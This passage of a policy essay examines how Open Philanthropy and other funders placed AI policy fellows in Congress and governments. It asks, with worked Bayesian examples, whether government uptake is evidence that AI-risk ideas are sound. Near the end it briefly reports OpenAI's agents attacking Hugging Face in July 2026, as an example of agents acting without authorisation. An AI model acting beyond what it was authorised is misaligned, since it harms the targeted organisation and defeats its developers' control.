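That think tank's own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career people from Congress and the administration, so the government has usually already chosen them and pays them. A sponsor can still shape what they learn and whom they meet. According to Transformer, the think tank also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that offers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

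The closest parallel in the executive branch is the network of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Press reports in 2022 said that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration. Grassley (2023), a Republican senator, summarised the reports in a letter to the White House science office. The money reportedly passed through the Federation of American Scientists because the 1970 personnel law did not allow Schmidt's philanthropic company to fund posts directly. One of the federation's fellows became the science office's acting chief of staff after six weeks.

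Schmidt's financial interests were broader than Dustin Moskovitz's known stake in Anthropic. Grassley listed Schmidt's reported investments, which included Google, two other technology companies and a defence contractor that specialises in AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), a commentary for the privacy group EPIC, also linked the funding to Schmidt's role in American AI policy. But Schmidt's company was one of more than 20 backers of the federation's programme, and Grassley requested records but did not claim to have found a breach of the rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was running "the same playbook".

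Before Horizon opened, Washington already had government staff paid by outside organisations, sponsors focused on a single subject, and billionaire donors. It is less common for one donor to fund so many stages of policymaking. Open Philanthropy supported researchers who argued that AI could be catastrophic, think tanks that turned the argument into proposals, and fellows in offices that might receive those proposals. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in recent months, most with links to effective altruism. An office that wanted a second opinion could easily have gone to another group with the same backers.

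The donor's main concern was also more contested than most. Congress already accepts that illness is a problem, so a doctor whose salary a foundation pays brings mostly knowledge and skill. AI fellows brought those too, but lawmakers still had to judge whether the catastrophe the funder feared was a real prospect.

### Scarcity or influence

One explanation for the placements is that governments needed people who understood AI and could not find or afford enough of them. Another is that a funder with a clear priority supplied people to advance that priority. Politico reported that both supporters and critics of effective altruism's role attributed the network's growth largely to Washington's lack of staff with technical expertise.

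The shortage was real. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which cost only $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Low pay makes the shortage harder to fix. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025), a working paper on congressional staff, found that House members' personal staff earned just under $45,000 a year on average between 2016 and 2022 and stayed in Congress for a little over two years. Horizon's regular fellows will get nearly three times as much in 2027. Inflation and differences in seniority explain part of the difference, but many offices would struggle to match the fellows' pay from a fixed budget, and AI companies pay far more.

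The two explanations predict somewhat different patterns.

| Question | If scarcity explains the placements | If influence explains them |
|---|---|---|
| Which offices get fellows? | Those that handle technology and lack experts, whether or not they are powerful | Those with the most power over AI policy |
| What do fellows work on? | Whatever technical work the office has | The funder's priorities, especially catastrophic risks |
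| What happens once governments hire their own experts? | Demand for fellows falls | The funder keeps trying to place them |

Horizon had fellows in the offices of the senators who were leading work on AI in 2023. This is consistent with a funder seeking influence, but also with one sending help where it was most needed, because those offices had the most AI work to do.

Müller and Spielkamp of the AI watchdog AlgorithmWatch noted in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that Senator Martin Heinrich had one of Open Philanthropy's fellows in 2022 and that Schumer later chose Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. They called this a demonstration of "direct institutional influence channels". The fellow did have access to an important senator, but the sequence doesn't show that the fellow's presence led to Schumer's choice or changed Heinrich's policies. A senator already interested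 in AI would be more likely both to want such a fellow and to get such an assignment.

The fellows' work is also mixed evidence. One fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which fits the explanation that Congress was short of staff. Todd Young's fellow worked mainly on a biotechnology commission, which could fit either explanation, because Young needed the help and biosecurity was also one of Open Philanthropy's priorities. Most of the first cohort went to think tanks and other non-profits, which a shortage of congressional staff cannot directly explain but Open Philanthropy's stated wish to build a community of policy specialists can.

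Comparing Horizon with TechCongress would be a better test, since both programmes respond to the same shortage. Researchers could compare the offices, subjects and drafts of only the AI specialists from each. If Horizon's fellows worked on catastrophic risk much more often than TechCongress's fellows in similar offices, the reason would probably be the funder's priorities or the kind of applicant those priorities attract.

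People who want these jobs are no longer scarce. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which once channelled Schmidt's money, announced the latest cohort of its AI safety policy fellowship. It had received 3,700 applications, according to its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). Many applicants may have lacked the right skills, but the availability of government jobs and pay now seem to limit placements more than interest does.

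Governments can do something about both. According to Transformer, Britain exempted its AI institute from the usual civil service pay limits, and the US Congress's audit office expanded its science and technology team from 49 people to more than 100 after 2019. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, has said he hopes programmes like his will one day be unnecessary.

A shortage of AI expertise better explains why offices accepted fellows, while a desire for influence better explains why Open Philanthropy paid for them. An office with no AI expert will usually welcome a free one, but the donor still has a say in what kind of expert is available.

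### How much staff change what legislators do

These placements would matter little if staff only carried out instructions. Political scientists have long disagreed about how much independent influence staff have, which is hard to measure because aides don't put their names on the bills they write.

Kao and Ji got around this by following aides who moved between House offices. If an office starts producing more bills when an aide arrives, and the aide's old office starts producing fewer, the aide was probably productive. They used payroll records from 2016 to 2022 for roughly 15,000 aides, of whom about 2,800 switched offices.

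Staff accounted for at least 40% of the difference in the number of bills between high-output and low-output offices. The number of bills began to change as soon as an aide arrived, and there was no sign of a rise beforehand. That makes it less likely that good aides were joining offices that were already improving.

Staff had less effect on partisan ideology. Representatives accounted for most of the variation between left and right, while staff tended to moderate the more extreme offices within each party. But on a second scale, which captures less partisan issues, staff accounted for 80% of the ideological differences. Rules for advanced AI did not divide the parties neatly in 2023, so this second result may be more relevant to the fellows. The scale was not designed to measure views on technology, though, and Kao and Ji did not study AI bills separately.

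Their data also leave out the people at the centre of this dispute, because House payroll records would not normally include a fellow paid by a non-profit, and the research did not cover the Senate, where the best-known Horizon fellows worked. Most bills die in committee, so an aide who helps an office write more bills has not necessarily changed the law.

An earlier study, *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017), found much smaller effects on a different measure. It covered seven Congresses, from 1997 to 2011, and tested whether members who had employed the same aide behaved more alike than their party, district and other characteristics would predict.

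Members' effectiveness scores measure how well they move bills through the House. When members shared senior staff, such as chiefs of staff, a one-point rise in the average score of a member's linked colleagues was associated with a 0.043-point rise in the member's own score. With policy aides included, the estimate fell to 0.013 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Policy aides seemed to matter more for voting, where the equivalent figure was 0.028. That figure is tiny compared with the effect of party, but the statistical evidence for it was fairly strong.

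Montgomery and Nyhan also checked whether like-minded people had simply chosen each other. They repeated the analysis using junior staff, who should have little influence, and, for legislative effectiveness, also using senior staff who moved between the offices only later. They found no clear effect in any of these checks, but the estimate for future moves was 0.027, with a margin of error that included the main result of 0.043. They concluded that both influence and self-selection probably contributed.

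There is less research on fellows themselves. For *Science communication in Congress* (2023), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 congressional staff who handled energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 science and engineering fellows who had served between 2015 and 2019. According to Fancy Comma's *Comparing Scientists’ and Non-Scientists’ Use of Science in Congress* (2024), the staff used science to defend positions their offices already held in about 70% of cases and to shape new or revised ones in about 30%, and fellows showed the same pattern.

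That is evidence against the idea that fellows rewrite a senator's policy. It may understate what an AI fellow could do, however, because most politicians already have a record on energy. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff often come to him saying some version of "my boss wants to do something on AI. That's all the direction I've gotten". A fellow has much more room to suggest a position in an office that hasn't settled on one.

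### Whether catastrophic risk crowded out present harms

Deborah Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress's limited attention would go to the wrong subject. Civil rights and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023, but Raji told Politico that the AI safety network was "much more coordinated."

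Similar complaints also appeared outside Washington. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate handles risk, discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

Müller and Spielkamp gave a philosophical argument for the charge. Some longtermists multiply the chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live, so even a 1% chance outweighs almost any harm that affects only people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp argued that anyone who reasons this way cannot treat discrimination or the loss of privacy as comparably important, even though work on near-term risks and work on long-term risks could in theory support each other. The danger they identified is real, but not everyone with these concerns takes the reasoning that far. Open Philanthropy, for instance, also spent money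 on malaria vaccines.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied to the critics that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Experiments can partly test whether people do so.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated several kinds of risk on measures that included whether AI could cause them, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

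People who read about existential threats became more likely to think that AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms. People in all the groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, by contrast, headlines about existential risk lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger third experiment showed no such effect. A small distraction effect remains possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

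The experiments tested the public, but the critics' charge is mainly about officials. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but a committee chair with six hearings to schedule has to leave something out, and an agency has to divide its budget. Reading a few headlines is also very different from working for a year beside a specialist in one kind of risk.

Public opinion may even have pulled politicians the other way, towards present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages focused on nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argued that campaigns built on existential risk had failed to mobilise the public for long. If officials did neglect present harms in 2023, the advice they received is a more likely cause than public pressure.

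Records of official work, such as hearings, staff hours and spending on each kind of harm, could answer the question better than surveys.

### The money on other sides

The civil society groups that opposed the network and wanted Congress to focus on present harms also depend on donors. Technology companies lobby openly for their own interests. According to Transformer's account of lobbying disclosures for 2025, Meta spent $26 million, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million.

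Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024, about a fifth of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI and Horizon's spending is not lobbying. A fellow who works in a senator's office every day may also have more effect per dollar than a lobbyist who has to ask for a meeting. But without the fellows, congressional offices that lacked their own experts would have relied more on briefings from companies, whose advice would not have been neutral because they would have to obey the rules they were explaining.

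## How much government uptake shows when the network helped to produce it

Some people cite government adoption as outside confirmation of AI safety ideas. If two governments looked into the danger and both found it serious, that seems to lend some support to the researchers who first warned of it. How much support depends on whether those governments would have noticed if the researchers were wrong.

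### Followers and witnesses

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He objected to simply counting how many other experts take each side, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence that the guru is right, because they would have agreed with him just as readily if he had been wrong.

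Goldman proved this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind. If one expert, X, believes a claim and another, Y, agrees, the ratio for Y's agreement is the probability that Y would agree with X if the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y would agree if it is false. A blind follower would agree with X either way, so both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio.

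Y's agreement with X may add no evidence even if Y doesn't follow X blindly. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right and 80% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio of the two rates is still 1. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Y's agreement with X can be evidence for X's view in two ways. Y might reach the same view without relying on X, as a second eyewitness or a separate experiment would. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for flaws that X missed, and agree only if the objections fail. Governments are more likely to provide evidence in the second way. Officials can hear the case for the dangers of AI from the network's researchers, and their agreement will still count as evidence if they would have rejected a bad case.

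*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that his principle is not true in general and that his proof relies on an unjustified assumption. The guru example leaves out how the followers found their guru. If they compared several and picked the one with the best record, the size of his following is some evidence that he is reliable. British ministers may likewise have judged Ian Hogarth's reliability well when they chose him to run the Taskforce, or they may have chosen him because they already agreed with his essay on the AI race.

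An easier test to apply, from the philosopher Zach Barnett, is whether an observer should have expected the agreement in advance. If someone could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as one person's. Anyone who had read Hogarth's essay could have predicted that his Taskforce would take the risks of frontier AI seriously. Few who saw Donald Trump repeal Joe Biden's order would have predicted that he would sign his own order on advanced models within a year and a half.

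Surprising agreement can be powerful evidence. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann looked at cases where independent witnesses who agree on an unlikely story are more credible than if they had agreed on a likelier one (Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*). For example, suppose two witnesses at a police line-up each have a 50% chance of having seen the culprit's face and otherwise pick at random. If the line-up has two people and both witnesses pick the same one, the chance that they are right is 90%. If it has ten people, each is less likely to be the culprit before anyone picks, but the chance that the witnesses are right rises to 93%, because two people guessing among ten rarely make the same choice.

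A supporter of AI safety could argue that governments were in a similar position. The fear that people might lose control of AI had sounded like science fiction to most officials a few years earlier, so two governments would be unlikely to take it up unless it had some basis. This argument works only if the governments decided separately. If a detective had told both witnesses to pick number seven, their agreement would show only what the detective believed.

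Bovens and Hartmann treated an unreliable source as one that answers at random. Such a source will seldom give the same answer three times, so consistency is reassuring. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, instead considered sources that are biased in one direction and can therefore make the same mistake every time. He found that this restored the common-sense view that varied evidence supports a claim better than more evidence of the same kind. A government body staffed by worried people is more like Claveau's biased source, since most of its mistakes would be false alarms.

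### How expert networks normally reach government

Experts can take government jobs and bring their ideas with them without manipulating anyone. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) called networks of such experts "epistemic communities". Their members are professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes and effects, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Officials who face a technical problem they don't understand turn to these networks, often after a crisis. The members then gain influence partly by taking posts in advisory and regulatory bodies. One case in the issue was the group of experts who helped governments develop policies to protect the ozone layer.

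On this view, Jason Matheny's move from a think tank to the White House was an ordinary way for knowledge to reach government. But Haas wrote that these communities "do not necessarily generate truth", and that their members judge claims by standards they set themselves. He also noted that officials sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they already want, and can blame the experts if it fails.

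The AI safety network only partly fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its members share values and a policy goal, but many other AI researchers dispute their central claims. Haas classed groups with shared goals but disputed knowledge as interest groups or social movements. He also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about cause and effect. The network's members expect the worst dangers to come from AI models that nobody has built yet, so it is hard to say which finding would undermine their beliefs.

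Haas's theory also makes agreement between governments weaker evidence for a policy. Members of an epistemic community talk to each other across borders and advise several governments, which then adopt similar policies whether or not the advice is right. Britain and the United States used some of the same people, such as Paul Christiano.

Haas recommended measuring a network's influence by comparing countries and periods in which it was active with others in which it was not. Researchers have seldom done this, according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), which found that most work on epistemic communities had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. There is therefore no good estimate of how often expert networks bring errors into government.

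### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being sound. A government considering the idea would adopt it with probability a = 0.6 if it is sound and b = 0.2 if it is unsound. Adoption is three times as likely if the idea is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying even odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1, so if the government adopts the idea, the person's belief that it is sound should rise to 75%.

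Now suppose that the idea's supporters have people inside the government. With probability q = 0.5, those people secure its adoption whatever its merits. Otherwise the government decides as before. The chances of adoption become:

- for a sound idea, q + (1 − q)a = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8
- for an unsound idea, q + (1 − q)b = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The placements have raised the chance of adopting a sound idea by a third and tripled the chance of adopting an unsound one. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to 1.33, and adoption now raises belief that an idea is sound to only 57%.

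A second government can help a lot or not at all, depending on what the two have in common.

| How two governments came to adopt the idea | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both decided unaided | 9 | 90% |
| Each had its own, separate placement effect | 1.78 | 64% |
| One shared placement effect drove both | 1.31 | 57% |

In the shared case, the network either succeeds in both governments or fails in both. If it fails, each government decides on the merits. The overall chance that both adopt is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68 for a sound idea and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 for an unsound one. Belief that the idea is sound is slightly lower than after one adoption, because a second adoption makes it more likely that the network succeeded.

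Disagreement between the two governments would be more encouraging, because it would rule out the shared effect, which would have made both adopt. With these numbers, belief would be 60%. Other numbers could reverse that result, but two governments that rely on the same network should never count as two fully independent pieces of evidence.

A government can refuse an idea only when the network's people have failed to secure its adoption, so the chances of refusal are (1 − q)(1 − a) for a sound idea and (1 − q)(1 − b) for an unsound one. The (1 − q) cancels out of the ratio, leaving 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so belief that the idea is sound falls to 33% whether q is 0 or 0.9. Placing people in government therefore weakens adoption as evidence for an idea without weakening refusal as evidence against it. Congress did not pass a licensing law even though Horizon had fellows in the offices of the senators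 leading work on AI, and by this reasoning that counts against licensing.

But opponents can weaken the evidence from refusals in the same way. If lobbyists had a 50% chance of blocking the idea whatever its merits, and the network had no placements, a refusal would lower belief only to 44%. IBM, Meta and Nvidia campaigned against strict rules for advanced AI, so Congress's inaction is also weak evidence. Adoption despite such lobbying is as strong evidence as adoption without it, because the lobbyists' chance of success cancels out, just as q does for refusals.

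### When the network's people are better judges

The network's defenders can object that this example treats its people only as advocates, when experts may also help a government tell good ideas from bad ones. Britain's science department had only one frontier AI researcher before Hogarth arrived. Suppose that expert staff raise a to 0.9 and cut b to 0.1, and that they have no power to push an idea through regardless of its merits. Adoption then raises belief to 90%, compared with 75% for a government without them.

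If the same experts also have a 50% chance of securing adoption regardless of the merits, belief reaches only 63%. The table shows how quickly the benefit of their expertise disappears as q rises.

| Chance that placement alone secures adoption (q) | Belief after adoption, ordinary staff | Belief after adoption, expert staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 74% |
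| 0.5 | 57% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 56% |

Uptake by a government with expert staff is stronger evidence than uptake by an unaided government of ordinary staff only if q is below about 0.23. When q is 0.5, uptake raises belief only from 50% to 67%, even if the government never makes a mistake when judging for itself, because its judgement plays no part half the time. A refusal by the expert government would be much stronger evidence, lowering belief from 50% to 10%.

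The example also assumes that q is the same for sound and unsound ideas, but a sound idea may attract more capable supporters, who find it easier to get jobs and win arguments. If q were 0.5 for a sound idea and 0.3 for an unsound one, adoption by a government with ordinary staff would raise belief to 65% instead of 57%. Placement would then be weak evidence for the idea, because supporters of an unsound idea would have been less likely to be placed.

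### Fitting the example to the cases

Critics of the network believe that q was high, meaning that officials would probably have adopted these ideas even if they were unsound. Supporters believe that q was low and that expert staff made governments better at judging such ideas. The cases only loosely limit what either side can reasonably claim.

The value of q depends on the decision. It was probably low for Rishi Sunak's decision to act, which he made before most of the Taskforce's researchers arrived. It could have been higher for the Taskforce's choice of partners, although the national security officials on its board could have objected.

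Section 4 of Biden's executive order is the best American evidence for a high q, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much of RAND's drafting survived in the final text. For licensing in Congress, q was evidently well below 1, since the law did not pass.

The values of a and b are even harder to estimate, because they describe what a government would do if nobody could push an idea through. Researchers could sort past expert warnings by whether they proved right or wrong, then count how many in each group governments acted on. Such a list would be hard to compile fairly, since people remember the warnings that came true and the panics that became famous. It would also have to leave out most warnings about AI, because no one yet knows which are right.

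Governments mainly adopted the idea that someone should test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. A minister who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% could sensibly pay for such testing, as governments pay for protection against many unlikely dangers. The creation of a testing institute therefore supports the claim that the risk is worth checking much more than it supports an estimate like Christiano's 15% over three years.

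Also, most people who follow this debate don't start at 50%. With a likelihood ratio of 1.33, someone who was 90% sure that an idea is sound should move to 92%, and someone who gave it a 10% chance should move to 13%. If q is near 0.5, government adoption is a poor reason for either of them to change their mind.

### How a funder can shift a field without corrupting anyone

The example so far assumes that a government judging for itself has a fair body of evidence to examine. Funding can bias that evidence years before an official reads it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) showed how this can happen even if every researcher is honest and the money changes no researcher's views.

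Their historical case is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which come before most heart attacks. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

Drug companies preferred to fund researchers who used the quicker method. Morganroth was sincere and held the same views before the companies paid him as afterwards. But the money let researchers like him publish far more, and they went on to write textbooks, organise conferences and sit on advisory panels of the US drug regulator. The companies did not need to attack the sceptics because they could fund other people. One researcher, Winkle, lost his contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects.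 In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check that selection alone could do this. It works as follows:

1. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%.
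2. Each researcher tries whichever treatment they think is better, shares the results with colleagues and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.
3. Their methods differ, so that some researchers honestly get results that make the worse treatment look better.
4. Now and then someone leaves. A newcomer takes over the method of an existing researcher, and the most productive researchers are the most likely to pass theirs on.
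5. A company pays for extra experiments by researchers whose methods favour the worse treatment.

The money never directly changed a simulated researcher's beliefs or methods. Even so, fewer researchers ended up using the better treatment, and larger payments made the result worse. The company had no such influence when all the researchers used the same method, because it could not select among them by method.

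Holman and Bruner also added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers on merit. This made matters worse, because the company's money had already made the researchers it funded more productive. The agency did much better when it ignored experiments the company had paid for.

Hogarth was in a similar position to that agency when he measured his team by its years of experience, some of it gained at organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. So few experts were available that he could hardly have ignored this experience.

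The model also shows why it is not enough for RAND and CSET to say that funders did not control their findings. Even if that is true of every report they published, the field could still be lopsided because Open Philanthropy chose which people and institutions would grow.

The comparison with drug companies is limited because Holman and Bruner assumed that the funder favoured the worse treatment. A funder that backed researchers with the better method would help a field reach the truth sooner, and the network's supporters believe that Open Philanthropy did this. Open Philanthropy also had no product to sell. AI companies pay for research too, and they may favour people who find their products safe.

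In the worked example, lopsided research would raise b even if the network had no one in government. If b rose from 0.2 to 0.4, adoption by an unaided government would raise belief to 60% instead of 75%. A second government that read the same research could easily make the same mistake.

Laypeople find this kind of bias especially hard to detect. Goldman cited a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by non-profits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader could notice that difference because the two groups had different sponsors. Goldman warned that when a whole field shares a bias, an outsider learns very little from finding more experts who agree. In AI safety, the sponsor suspected of causing bias is a non-profit, so comparing non-profits with companies would not expose the bias.

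### The genetic fallacy

Critics of the network can easily commit the genetic fallacy, which is to treat a claim as false because of where it came from. In the worked example, placements can at most remove the evidence that adoption provides for the idea. If q were 1, so that the government was certain to adopt the idea whatever its merits, belief would stay at 50%. Someone who learns that the network helped to produce a policy should go back to what they would have believed without that policy, not conclude that AI is safe.

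Goldman's example of a guru illustrates the same point. His followers' agreement adds no evidence beyond his word, but they are exactly as reliable as he is. Likewise, even if effective altruism did build a "pipeline" of AI doom, as the memo circulating in the White House claimed, the danger could still be real.

A claim's origin matters to a listener who has to take the speaker's word for it. A senator who can't evaluate an argument about neural networks has reason to ask who paid the person making it. Holman and Bruner report that some industry scientists find this suspicion irrational because they trained at the same universities and with the same mentors as other scientists. Their shared training is a fair response to an accusation of dishonesty, but it doesn't address how funders choose whom to support.

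People with the right skills can check a public argument or test instead of relying on the author's word. A sceptic who rejects a well-documented test because Open Philanthropy once funded the tester's employer is ignoring the better evidence in the test's documentation.

Almost anyone can eventually check a prediction. Goldman thought that an expert's record might be the best evidence available to a layperson. Only a specialist can work out that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but everyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. Some AI safety warnings have also become easier to check. Researchers had long worried that capable AI agents would do things their developers had not authorised, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A fair record would also include the field's failed predictions, and a break-in at one company is far less serious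 than human extinction. But anyone can weigh the attack as evidence without knowing who worked for which government.

### Which kinds of uptake count for most

The network influences some kinds of government uptake more than others. The table lists them from most to least dependent on the network.

| Kind of uptake | How the network could affect it | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Posts filled by the network's people | Directly | Their views were predictable |
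| Budgets set by finance ministries | By persuading the ministers who ask for money | Finance officials know little about AI |
| Findings by security agencies | Through shared staff and testing methods | Mostly secret, and mainly about hacking and weapons |
| Measures by governments hostile to the network | Very little, though companies with ties may supply information | Political motives |
| Published tests that others can repeat | Through the choice of what to test | They cover only what someone has tested |

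The appointment of someone from the network to a government post is almost no evidence that the network's ideas are right. When Christiano warned about AI while he was a government official, he was expressing a view he had held for years. His appointment shows only that officials valued his expertise.

A budget is better evidence because finance ministries get funding requests from every department and have reason to refuse most of them. The Frontier AI Taskforce said the Treasury controlled its spending in the same way as other departmental spending. Labour's later funding of the institute is more informative than the original money, since Labour had not created the institute. But Treasury officials are better at judging whether a department is wasting money than whether an AI model can deceive its developers.

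Approval from independent officials is weak evidence that an idea is sound unless they can tell sound ideas from unsound ones. If the network had a 10% chance of securing a budget whatever its merits, and finance officials otherwise approved 50% of sound requests about AI and 40% of unsound ones, approval would raise the probability that a request was sound from 50% to only 54%. With the same 10% chance, approval from a security agency that otherwise approved 90% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones would raise it to 83%.

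Security agencies can come much closer to this because they have technical staff and can try the models themselves, as the US National Security Agency did with Anthropic's Mythos. They also have their own reasons to study hacking. They are not neutral, though, since a new threat can justify asking for more money. They classify most of what they find, so outsiders usually have to infer it from what governments do next.

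Measures taken by a hostile government are even more persuasive, at least as evidence that the network did not arrange them. The value of q was probably close to zero for both the order Trump signed in June 2026 and the restriction his administration placed on Anthropic's best models that month.

Hostile officials may still act for reasons unrelated to whether an idea is sound. Trump, for instance, reached his voluntary accord with AI companies just before an election. A measure also has to match the claim it is used to support. The June restriction kept foreign users away from powerful models, so it is evidence that officials feared what those users might do, not that they expected the models to escape human control.

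Published tests rank highest because a reader does not have to trust the government that ran them. The network's people may have chosen the questions, but critics can add others, including some about present harms. But only groups with the developer's permission can repeat the tests on the most capable models. When the American centre stopped publishing, outsiders lost the evidence that depended least on who worked there.
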